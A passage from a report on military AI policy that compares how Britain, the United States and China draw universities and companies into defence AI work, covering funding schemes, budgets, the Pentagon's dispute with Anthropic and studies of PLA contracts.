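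The £182 million that ministers and universities often mention alongside the alliance is the budget of a wider defence skills package. The ministry's guidance stated explicitly that membership of the alliance came with no funding. The largest part of the package, £80 million, goes to 24 universities and colleges in England, chosen from 112 applicants. They will use £50 million to create almost 2,500 student places, chiefly in engineering and computer science, and £30 million to build teaching facilities. Another £50 million of the package pays for five technical colleges, in Blackpool, Plymouth, Lincoln, Rotherham and Yeovil (UK government's *24 universities and colleges awarded investment to boost student places and strengthen*).

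That leaves £52 million for everything else in the package. The UK government's *Major skills boost at the heart of transformative new Defence Industrial Strategy* lists short courses for defence workers, science programmes for schoolchildren, a clearing system for apprentices and graduates, a recruitment campaign and the alliance, but no research grants.

Even before the alliance existed, interest in it could help a university win money. In non-binding guidance, Smith and Pollard asked the Office for Students to consider bidders' engagement with the alliance when awarding the £80 million. They also required the regulator to take account of any significant security concerns the ministry had about a bidder's research partners or funders. Of the 24 winners, 13 later became founding members of the alliance. Both competitions favoured universities with defence links, so this overlap doesn't show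 that a letter of intent won anyone the money. But the ministry has also raised the possibility of "exclusive, or advantaged" funding for members in future, so a university short of money may feel pressure to join.

### The dispute on campus

Protesters were targeting defence companies at universities before applications opened. Pashby reports that activists stopped a presentation by the defence company Thales at a Queen's University Belfast conference in February 2026. In March, others disrupted a careers fair at the University of Central Lancashire, now the University of Lancashire, because the arms manufacturer BAE Systems was there. Both universities are now founding members, so under clause 2c they have promised to support such companies at careers events.

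In late May the campaign group Demilitarise Education issued a statement against the alliance, with ten endorsements from groups including the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Quakers in Britain. *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance*, as the Stop the War Coalition published it, argues that the scheme will draw research away from social and environmental problems and make universities dependent on military money. The signatories wanted university senates and governing bodies to hold open votes before joining. The statement makes one factual mistake, attributing the whole £182 million to the technical colleges, but describes clause 1a accurately.

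The campaigners also dispute the economic case. Demilitarise Education's October article, *Defence Universities Alliance*, cites an estimate that £1 million of defence spending creates 2.4 jobs, compared with nearly ten from capital investment in sectors such as education and energy. If the estimate is right, it weakens the government's claim that defence is "an engine for growth", but it has little bearing on whether Britain needs the engineers for its security.

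At UCL, the students' union president and other student officers wrote to the provost asking him to withdraw the university's expression of interest. They objected that the alliance puts military ideas of security above civilian and humanitarian ones, and that the university hadn't properly consulted staff and students. The UCL branch of the University and College Union, which represents academic staff, warned of "greater state control". Musgrove (2026), in *UCL joins Defence Universities Alliance despite backlash*, a report for a student magazine, also describes the university's reply. The vice-provost's office wrote that UCL's application only described what it was already doing, and so committed it to nothing new. It said that ethical review of individual projects would continue as before, and that UCL could leave whenever it wished.

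The last two points are sound, but the first is hard to reconcile with the charter. UCL's application may have described existing work, but the university also had to declare that it intended to sign the charter, which commits members to "actively growing" defence research, and the ministry awarded marks for plans to do more. UCL could have defended that growth openly. Its provost, Michael Spence, came closer to doing so in a separate statement, which argued that researchers who want to work on security should have the same opportunities and funding routes as those in other fields. He accepted that membership might divide opinion and promised to keep it under review.

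Other universities have given similar assurances. Oxford cites academic freedom and ethical governance, and notes that many of the technologies involved also have civilian uses. Newcastle University (2026) says its membership supports "sovereign capabilities" under the highest ethical standards. But Mansfield (2026) reports in *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance* that in September the UCU branches at Cardiff and Swansea passed motions against their universities' membership.

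The ministry's main answers to such worries, set out in its own documents, are that membership is voluntary, careers advice must stay balanced, and the alliance will last only while it benefits both sides. But the critics' best evidence comes from the same documents. University leaders tend to describe the alliance as a continuation of their existing work, while the ministry's stated purpose is to "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security". If the ministry succeeds, the alliance will have changed the universities' work, contrary to their leaders' description.

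Some of these concerns have also appeared in defence circles. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*, a commentary by Meghan Udale, a doctoral student at Newcastle. Writing for herself and not the institute, Udale is sympathetic to the aim but wary of the method. She warns that defence needs confidentiality while universities need openness. She also predicts trouble with recruitment, because commercial employers already pay more for graduates in AI and cyber security and some students may avoid a university with formal ties to the military.

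Udale worries that if the alliance only sends more students to defence companies, large contractors could end up with both the talent and the intellectual property that public money helped to create. This matters for autonomy as well as fairness, because the charter commits members to help "the defence sector" without requiring its companies to be British. Udale notes that many universities already have relationships with large contractors such as BAE Systems and the American company Lockheed Martin. An engineer who trains on a publicly funded course and then joins a foreign company's British office may still be useful to the armed forces, but does less to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers.

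### Buying British software

New courses will take years to produce engineers. The government is also paying British start-ups for software it can use sooner, through Sovereign AI, a programme to support the country's AI companies. The programme's £180 million procurement scheme makes the state an early customer. Companies develop a product for a public body, test it in real conditions and keep the intellectual property. On 2 December 2026 ministers announced the first two contracts, one of them for defence (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026).

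Arondite, a company of about 80 people, won the defence contract, worth £3.1 million. Its platform, Cobalt, already helps the Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade coordinate missions. Under the contract, Arondite will extend Cobalt so that the forces can switch between AI models from a wide range of suppliers without rebuilding the underlying systems. The Cabinet Office says this will increase "strategic autonomy".

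Being able to change models within days should put a military in a somewhat stronger position when a supplier raises its prices, goes out of business or objects to how the forces use its product. France has put more weight on having a national supplier, Mistral, whereas the Arondite contract is meant to make any one supplier easier to replace. But a choice of suppliers doesn't help if all the best ones are in the same foreign country and its government restricts exports. The forces would also come to rely on Cobalt, Arondite's platform. That dependence is less of a concern because Arondite is British and will do the work in Britain, but the company keeps the intellectual property, and its platform could be harder to replace than a model.

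The other winner, Doubleword, addresses part of the export problem, although its £2 million contract is for government in general. It will run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on computers in Britain. If a foreign developer stopped releasing new versions, the government could keep using the copies it already had. The two contracts together make up less than 3% of the scheme's budget, so they indicate the government's aims better than its progress.

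Closer cooperation with the United States may make Britain less autonomous in military AI. The ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (RAID) is leading the work that Arondite's contract supports. In September 2026 the same taskforce became the British side of a partnership with the Pentagon's AI office on "trusted and interoperable" systems (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). Interoperable systems let allies fight together and needn't be American, but the easiest way to work with a much larger ally is often to adopt its standards.

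### Training models on Ukraine's war

Britain has no data for training military AI comparable to what Ukraine has gathered since Russia's full-scale invasion. Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors have recorded tanks, artillery, infantry and drones in combat, and Ukraine uses the images to train models through its Avengers Labs platform. On 24 August 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed an agreement in Kyiv that made Britain the first foreign partner to gain access (Prime Minister's Office, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026)).

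In return, Ukraine can call on British universities, researchers and technology companies to help with its urgent military problems. One joint project will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots, which could help both countries' forces. Ukraine gets this help without giving away the data, perhaps its strongest asset in dealing with richer allies.

The first pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that detects people approaching a site. The government intends to use it at a British defence base against "protestors and hostile actors", and has suggested airports, prisons and railways as later sites. Battlefield data can therefore contribute to domestic surveillance as well as to Ukraine's defence, which matters for academics deciding whether to help with such work.

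Denmark joined Avengers Labs in November 2026. *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, explains the arrangement more precisely than the British announcement did. The platform holds 5 million frames, most of them from DELTA, a Ukrainian combat system. Partners train, adjust and test models in a secure environment without direct access to the images. Denmark can then use the results to develop its own defence systems. Britain probably works under the same limits, since the Ukrainian ministry describes them as applying to partners in general, although Downing Street spoke of access to the "database".

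Whether the agreement makes Britain more autonomous depends on what it would have left if access ended. British developers would presumably keep the models they had already trained, which could recognise Russian equipment in mud, smoke and poor light better than a model trained on clean photographs. By that measure the agreement adds to Britain's autonomy, because the country could rely less on buying finished targeting software from the United States.

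The dependence would show up later, as British models slowly became less accurate without new Ukrainian images. Armies change their camouflage and vehicles, and models can fail to recognise drones that look new to them. Developers who can't see the dataset may also struggle to trace a model's mistake to its cause, such as a civilian lorry labelled as a military one. Much of what the models learn will be specific to one war, so a system that performs well in eastern Ukraine may do badly in the Arctic or at sea, where British forces also expect to operate.

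This dependence is less one-sided than France's reliance on Nvidia, because Ukraine needs British support and so has good reason to keep the arrangement going. But Britain still falls short of the standard Rondepierre set for France, which is being able to do the work itself if it loses access. To meet that standard, Britain would have to collect and label its own images from exercises and operations while it still has Ukraine's to compare them with. The work would be slow and rather dull, but the graduates funded by the skills package could do much of it.

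## The United States: more money for autonomous weapons, less for university research

Britain is trying to bring its universities closer to the defence ministry. American universities have had such ties for about seventy years, and the military funded much of AI's development as an academic field. The Pentagon now wants to spend far more on drones and the software that coordinates them, and somewhat less on early research at universities. Both changes depend on Congress, which had not decided on either by 8 December 2026.

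### Seventy years of military money for academic AI

The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, paid for one of the first neural networks, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the Navy showed to reporters in 1958. The Army and the Air Force opened their own research offices in the early 1950s. All three offices still give grants to academics.

The Eisenhower administration created the agency now called DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to prevent another technological surprise. From 1962 its computing office gave large sums to a few universities, including MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. Researchers there could pursue a question for years without having to show that the answer had a military use.

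In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct relationship to a military function. Congress soon softened the rule, but DARPA kept asking for clearer applications. The agency cut back on AI in the mid-1970s, partly because a speech-understanding programme had disappointed its managers. It returned to AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on projects such as a self-driving military vehicle. Within a few years, it cut the AI work again. DARPA's races for driverless cars were more successful. A Stanford team won in 2005, and several of the competitors later helped found the self-driving car industry.

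Military funding was therefore generous but unsteady. American supporters of defence science often complain that erratic budgets drive good people out of a field, and this record gives that complaint some support.

### How a grant works

An academic usually starts from a standing announcement in which a research office lists the subjects it wants to fund. The academic sends a short outline to a programme officer, who can discourage a weak idea before anyone writes a full proposal. The officer then asks other scientists to review the proposal and weighs its quality against its possible value to the military.

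The money goes to the university, which keeps part of it for overheads. Most of the rest pays researchers and doctoral students, often for three years. They can normally publish what they find. The university can own any inventions, but the government may use them without paying.

DARPA keeps more control. A programme manager, who typically stays for three to five years, sets a technical goal and chooses several teams to pursue it, often mixing universities with companies. The manager can drop a team that misses its milestones. This approach works better for problems where success is easy to measure, such as building a car that drives itself across a desert, than for open-ended theory.

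The Pentagon also checks applicants' foreign ties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new text of the annual defence policy bill, would write the Pentagon's research security programme into permanent law and extend a limit on funding joint work with certain academic institutions, many of them Chinese.

### A request for $54.6 billion

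The largest increase in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for AI-related work is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

The group took over from Replicator, a Biden administration plan to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in battle. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder". He said its staff work directly with companies to test drones and the software that coordinates them, and that the armed services will run many of the resulting programmes.

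The 240-fold increase exaggerates the change, because the Pentagon was already spending on drones under other names. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* puts the previous year's request at $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. The comparable total for 2027 is more than $70 billion, so the category would still grow a little over fourfold in one year.

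Much of the money would pay for things other than AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of the request:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Moving supplies under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy, which lets machines work together | 4.5 |
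| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is plainly for AI, though the other budget lines will include some AI spending. Not every drone is an autonomous weapon, since a person can fly one by remote control and choose its target. But in October Pete Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years, and it would be hard to find human pilots for that many.

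The Pentagon classed the whole request as research and development, even though about a third of it is for buying equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped to present the budget, said this was because drone technology changes within weeks, so the group would rarely buy a large batch of one model. The Pentagon makes a similar case for flexible software budgets. Under this classification, a huge rise in "research" spending could go almost entirely to drone makers.

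### What Congress has agreed to

A budget request is only the president's proposal. Congress then works on two separate laws. An authorisation act sets policy and approves programmes up to a certain amount, but normally provides no money. An appropriations act provides the money.

The Pentagon asked for most of the DAWG money through a third route, reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a spending or tax bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The table shows the group's budget at each stage, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) and, for November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

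| Stage | Base budget | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request, April | $1.0 billion | $53.6 billion |
| Authorisation bill, Senate committee, June | $1.0 billion | Outside the bill |
| Appropriations bill, House committee, June | $1.0 billion | Outside the bill |
| Authorisation bill, full House, July | $1.0 billion | Outside the bill |
| Appropriations bill, Senate committee, November | $3 billion in additional funds | Outside the bill |
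| In law by 8 December | No full-year amount | Nothing |

Hurst said the Pentagon had used reconciliation for one-off increases and fast-changing technology because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money. The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee disliked the plan, arguing in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that important programmes need steady annual funding. It added that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money. Congress also loses some control over the spending. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2025 law came without the usual document tying each sum to a line in the budget.

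The midterm elections have made the $53.6 billion unlikely. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and most of them oppose the increase. Republicans could still act before then, but *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) described a divided party. The House had adopted a plan with $60 billion for defence, far below the $350 billion that President Trump wanted for all military purposes, and the Senate hadn't voted on one. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, wasn't sure he had the votes.

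A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller bill to pay for operations in Venezuela and Iran might still be possible. The likely Democratic chair of his committee has talked about capping defence spending at $1 trillion, McDougall reported in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026).

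Senate appropriators responded by moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their ordinary bill, including the additional $3 billion for DAWG. Even if that addition survives, the group would get less than a tenth of what the Pentagon requested. Hegseth was still seeking about $50 billion through reconciliation in October. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion in the budget, but the Congressional Research Service lists the $53.6 billion as reconciliation money, so the two are probably the same request.

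The Pentagon is working under a temporary funding law that expires on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. The same package contains full-year budgets for military construction and veterans, but not for defence in general, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). Temporary funding laws generally hold programmes near the previous year's level, so DAWG's funding over the winter may be much closer to $226 million a year than to $54.6 billion.

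The Pentagon is reorganising anyway, and plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, working by October 2027. Creating the command properly requires legislation, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a November memo saying that Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The Senate committee's authorisation bill would withhold part of DAWG's money and of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws required.

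### How large is the cut to early research?

In the same budget, the Pentagon asked for less money for basic research. Published estimates of the cut range from 6% to more than 100% of the basic research budget.

A table in *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request*, from Harvard University's federal relations office, lists defence basic research at $2,374 million in fiscal 2026 and $2,232 million in the 2027 request, and marks the figures as preliminary. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* gives the other large estimate.

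| Estimate of the cut | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $142 million, or 6% | Harvard's dollar figures | Basic research, 2026 budget to 2027 request |
| 9% | Harvard's text and percentage column | Basic research, apparently from a different starting figure |
| About 15% | Calculated from Harvard's table | Basic research, 2025 budget to 2027 request |
| $3.7 billion | Defense One | Described as basic research, but larger than that whole account |
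| $4.5 billion, or about a third | Defense One | Apparently basic and applied research together |

The 6% figure is the safest for a single year, because anyone can recalculate it from the two amounts. The 15% figure is also useful, since Congress had already cut basic research funding by almost 10% in 2026. Defense One's $3.7 billion can't be right for basic research. It includes $2.6 billion from the Space Force alone, so it probably includes later-stage work. The headline's "one-third" is misleading too, because the Pentagon requested a total of $343.7 billion for research and development, including the reconciliation money.

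The two sources do agree about applied research. Harvard's dollar figures show a 19% cut, from $7.2 billion to $5.9 billion, and Defense One also reports a drop of about $1.3 billion. Applied research would therefore lose about nine times as much as basic research. Harvard's percentage column shows a small increase for applied research, which is another reason to trust the dollar figures.

If universities still do about half of the Pentagon's basic research, as they did in 2016, the one-year cut would cost them around $70 million across all subjects, from chemistry to oceanography. That would hurt the affected laboratories, but the full $142 million cut equals only about 0.3% of the drone funding the Pentagon wants for DAWG.

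Cuts to the civilian budget could affect academic AI much more. The administration also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of university computer science, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. It named AI as a priority for the foundation but reduced its AI funding too. It estimated that the number of awards would fall from 7,400 in 2025 to 2,900. Congress mostly rejected or softened such cuts in 2026 and may do so again. If Congress approved them, computer scientists would depend more on the Pentagon for funding, even though it would also be spending less on their research.

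### What the contracts show

Budget lines rarely isolate AI, so Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) looked at contracts in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution. They searched a commercial database for new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and found 1,743 between September 2023 and March 2026. The Department of Defense awarded 1,319 of them.

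The defence contracts have a potential value of $90.7 billion, almost 99% of the total for all agencies. Potential value is the most a contract could be worth if the government took up every option and placed every order the contract allows. Most of the potential value in the study is in contracts where officials set a price for each order separately, so the government can stop ordering whenever it likes. All agencies together had legally committed, or "obligated", only $7.2 billion to particular work, less than 8% of the total potential value. The $90.7 billion is therefore not a budget or a measure of spending in any one year.

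The study reports that obligations have risen 966% since its 2024 edition, but that edition covered about 20 months and the new one covers about 30. Obligations per month grew about sevenfold.

A keyword search misses classified work and contracts whose descriptions say "machine learning", "autonomy" or "computer vision". It also misses AI inside a larger purchase, such as the targeting software in a missile. It can overcount too, by including the full value of a contract in which AI is a small part. The study covers only contracts, so it leaves out research grants, which provide much of universities' military funding. The study is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon dominates openly labelled federal purchases of AI, but poor evidence of how much the Pentagon spends on academic research.

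Large established companies hold most of the contract value, although 87% of the companies have only one or two contracts. The study describes the many small suppliers as a sign of a healthy market, but a market with hundreds of them can still depend on very few companies for the most capable models.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Strategic autonomy usually concerns foreign suppliers, but in 2026 the Pentagon argued with an American company over how it could use that company's product.

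Anthropic had loosened the terms on which national security agencies could use its AI model, Claude. Its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, but Anthropic refused.

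On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that the law and an elected government should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier's contract shouldn't add limits. A commander also can't safely plan around software if its maker might object halfway through an operation. Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells, and that Claude could end up controlling armed drones or helping the government watch its own citizens. It sued in March, calling the government's response an "unlawful campaign of retaliation".

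Each side has since won a victory in court. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She found no real basis to believe that the company would sabotage its own model, as Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. But it blocked the wider campaign, which included telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with Anthropic, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

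The D.C. Circuit ruled on a narrower question on 25 September. By two votes to one, it upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law on procurement security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The exclusion stands unless the court changes its ruling. In October, 17 former officials from both parties asked it to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026).

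The Pentagon could withstand its quarrel with Anthropic because it had other American suppliers. OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic. By the end of August, the Pentagon's internal AI portal offered ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Google's Gemini, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). A similar quarrel would have been much harder for France, whose only national supplier of leading models is Mistral.

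Even so, the change was not finished when the 180 days ran out on 2 September. More than a week later, officials still expected to need until October to move all classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Such a delay is manageable in peacetime but could be serious in a war.

Competition between suppliers also protects the Pentagon less if several of them object to the same thing. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier can't make a company develop the model the Pentagon wants. It may discourage other companies from setting conditions, or discourage some from selling to the military at all.

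### Can industry replace public research?

The budget documents barely explain the research cuts, although one of them refers to "unnecessary spending and excessive bureaucracy". Defense One offers a better argument: technology companies now spend so much on research that the government can spend less. It cites a finding by the consultancy KPMG that companies making dual-use products put more of their own money into research than traditional arms manufacturers do. Venture capital for defence start-ups is also rising.

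The argument for spending less on university research is more convincing for AI than for most subjects. No university can match the computing power of a leading AI company, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Another $142 million in academic grants would hardly help the Pentagon get a stronger general-purpose model.

Defense One's own example, Ukraine, is weaker. It reports that more than a thousand defence start-ups have grown there with "very limited government help", but also that the Ukrainian government has set aside about $20 billion for military research and development this year. Those companies have a desperate and well-funded customer, so their success is little evidence of what industry would do without public money.

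The main reply is that companies and basic research grants pay for different work. A company needs a product within a few years, and basic research rarely offers one. More than half a century passed between Rosenblatt's perceptron and the commercial success of neural networks, and few investors would wait that long. Public funders can, though they don't always, as DARPA's cuts to AI funding in the 1970s and 1980s show. Several agencies with different priorities are also less likely to abandon an idea all at once.

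Grants also produce published results and trained people, both of which companies tend to undersupply. A military laboratory or a small drone maker can use published results for free. Rival armies can read them too, so a defence ministry may reasonably value openness less than a university does. A company that hires a new PhD in machine learning usually hasn't paid for the training, and each company has an incentive to leave that cost to someone else.

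Private research also depends partly on public spending. The Senate appropriators argued that companies invest in research and production when the Pentagon's orders are predictable, and that one-off sums discourage such investment. On this view, a large temporary drone budget and shrinking research accounts are a poor way to get companies to invest more.

Industry can probably take over much of the applied work close to a product, where the administration proposed the larger cut. It is less able to replace open-ended research and doctoral training, and cutting those would save little.

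Some members of Congress oppose the cuts because of competition with China. In a November 2025 letter, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that the United States was dismantling the foundations of its scientific leadership while Beijing planned to keep accelerating. According to Defense One, China reported spending $569 billion on research and engineering last year. That figure probably includes spending by Chinese companies, so it isn't comparable with a Pentagon budget line, and it doesn't show how much of the work is military.

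## China: what military contract notices show about universities

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post online notices for some of the work they need and announce who wins the contracts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed thousands of these notices from 2023 and 2024. The winners include civilian universities as well as arms companies, though the universities' contracts are usually small.

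### What military-civil fusion is

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military modernisation. It reverses a policy from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy.

According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), the first of two CSET studies, fusion is meant to let the PLA use civilian technology and resources. It is also meant to make arms suppliers compete, because the state companies that dominate the industry have long been inefficient.

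In 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission, headed by Xi, to lead the policy of military-civil fusion. Responsibility for universities is divided among more bodies. The industry ministry oversees the Seven Sons of National Defence, while the education ministry and provincial governments supervise most civilian universities. PLA bodies, and less often state arms companies, place the contracts. It isn't clear why officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the policy's goals.

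The Seven Sons are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. They routinely do military work. Nanjing University of Science and Technology, for example, teaches courses on target recognition and intelligent rockets.

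Civilian universities usually take part in military-civil fusion through agreements, licences and individual contracts. Tsinghua University in Beijing has signed cooperation agreements with two state companies that build missiles and spacecraft. Fudan University's microelectronics school lists fusion among its guiding goals, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks.

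### How CSET found and sorted the contracts

McFaul and colleagues started with notices of winning bids and single-supplier contracts. They searched these for Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "swarm", then checked each result's title against another keyword list and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini whether the purchase fitted their definition of AI-related. A person decided whenever the two checks disagreed. This left 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024.

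Their broad definition leaves out medical systems but includes data collection, drones and other hardware that might carry AI. The keyword list for titles contains words as general as "data", "server" and "analysis", so some ordinary computing was probably included when the model also mistook it for AI. The Brookings study of American contracts used a much narrower search, so the two totals can't be compared.

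The researchers found 1,560 contract winners. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report state ownership.

That last category is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on what companies disclose. The most successful company in it, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech translation system. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a large AI company that worked on the government's surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. After iFlytek Digital was sold in 2021, its ultimate owners included iFlytek executives.

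### Who won, by number and by value

The table covers only the 338 repeat winners. The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is an estimate, calculated from their average contract value and the share of their contracts that list no price.

| Group | Organisations | Contracts | Total of published prices | Average published price | Contracts without a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
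| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |

Newer suppliers won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. State-owned enterprises won about a quarter of the contracts and 63% of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars, drones and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other state company. Universities and other research institutions also won about a quarter of the contracts, but only 11% of the money.

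The researchers didn't classify the roughly 1,200 organisations that won a single contract each. These organisations account for more than two fifths of all the awards, so the true division could be rather different.

Among research institutions, the Seven Sons won 114 contracts and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge network of state institutes, won 92. Together they won half of the contracts, and most of the rest went to civilian universities. Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33, the most of the Seven Sons. One of its contracts, worth almost $700,000, was to design and verify an algorithm for an unnamed model of equipment. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to help swarms of underwater drones reorganise their mission while keeping formation.

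Some of the civilian winners had no prominent military links. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, keeps a tracker that rates Chinese universities by their defence ties. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, it rated 14 as medium or low risk and didn't list another eight. Beijing University of Technology, one of the eight unlisted universities, won a contract for a hardware prototype to help groups of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

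### One contract at Shanghai Jiao Tong University

Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of China's leading centres of AI research, won 15 of the contracts, more than Harbin Engineering University's ten, although it isn't directly affiliated with the military. At the average contract value for a research institution, the 15 would have brought in about $2.4 million over two years, a small sum for a university of this rank.

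A notice from November 2023 awarded it a contract for "Research on Bidirectional Control Method for Neural Network Decision-Making Module". A decision-making module takes in information and chooses an action, such as where a drone should fly next. "Bidirectional control" may mean that commands and corrections pass both ways between the module and its operator or a machine. Engineers could use such a module to steer a drone, play the enemy in a training simulation or advise a commander.

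The study doesn't give the price, the PLA body that wanted the work or the intended use. McFaul and colleagues write that the civilian universities' contracts "are not for basic research; they have clear military applications". This contract's title supports the claim that the work isn't basic research, because it describes a particular method for a particular component, which the Pentagon would probably class as applied research. It is reasonable to infer a military application from who published the notice, but the title doesn't identify the application. Tsinghua's contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones is easier to interpret, because the software would help engineers test whether a drone can be fooled.

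The evidence of Shanghai Jiao Tong's military ties is stronger outside AI. Kharon reported that a laboratory in the university's materials school had worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, while maintaining research ties with American universities. At least five of the university's schools hold licences for military-quality research or products. In a 2022 speech, the university's president promoted its work on military-civil fusion.

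### What the PLA asked for

CSET's second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), analyses more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. These requests come from an earlier stage of the process, when a PLA buyer describes what it wants and invites suppliers to bid. The study concentrates on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. The table lists some of the requests.

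| Field | Request |
|---|---|
| Command | A system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once, over more than 200 miles |
| Forecasting | Software to predict how certain types of event will develop |
| Undersea warfare | AI that recognises underwater targets from their sound |
| Space | Tools to detect satellite communications and interfere with them |
| Influence | A deepfake system using source material in at least ten languages, as well as tools to detect deepfakes |
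| Base security | Cameras that can recognise people wearing masks |

Many requests were for technology to counter American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. Others were for tools to use within China, including a portable deepfake system for Tibet. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is particularly interested in software that supports decisions because its leaders distrust their officers' judgement.

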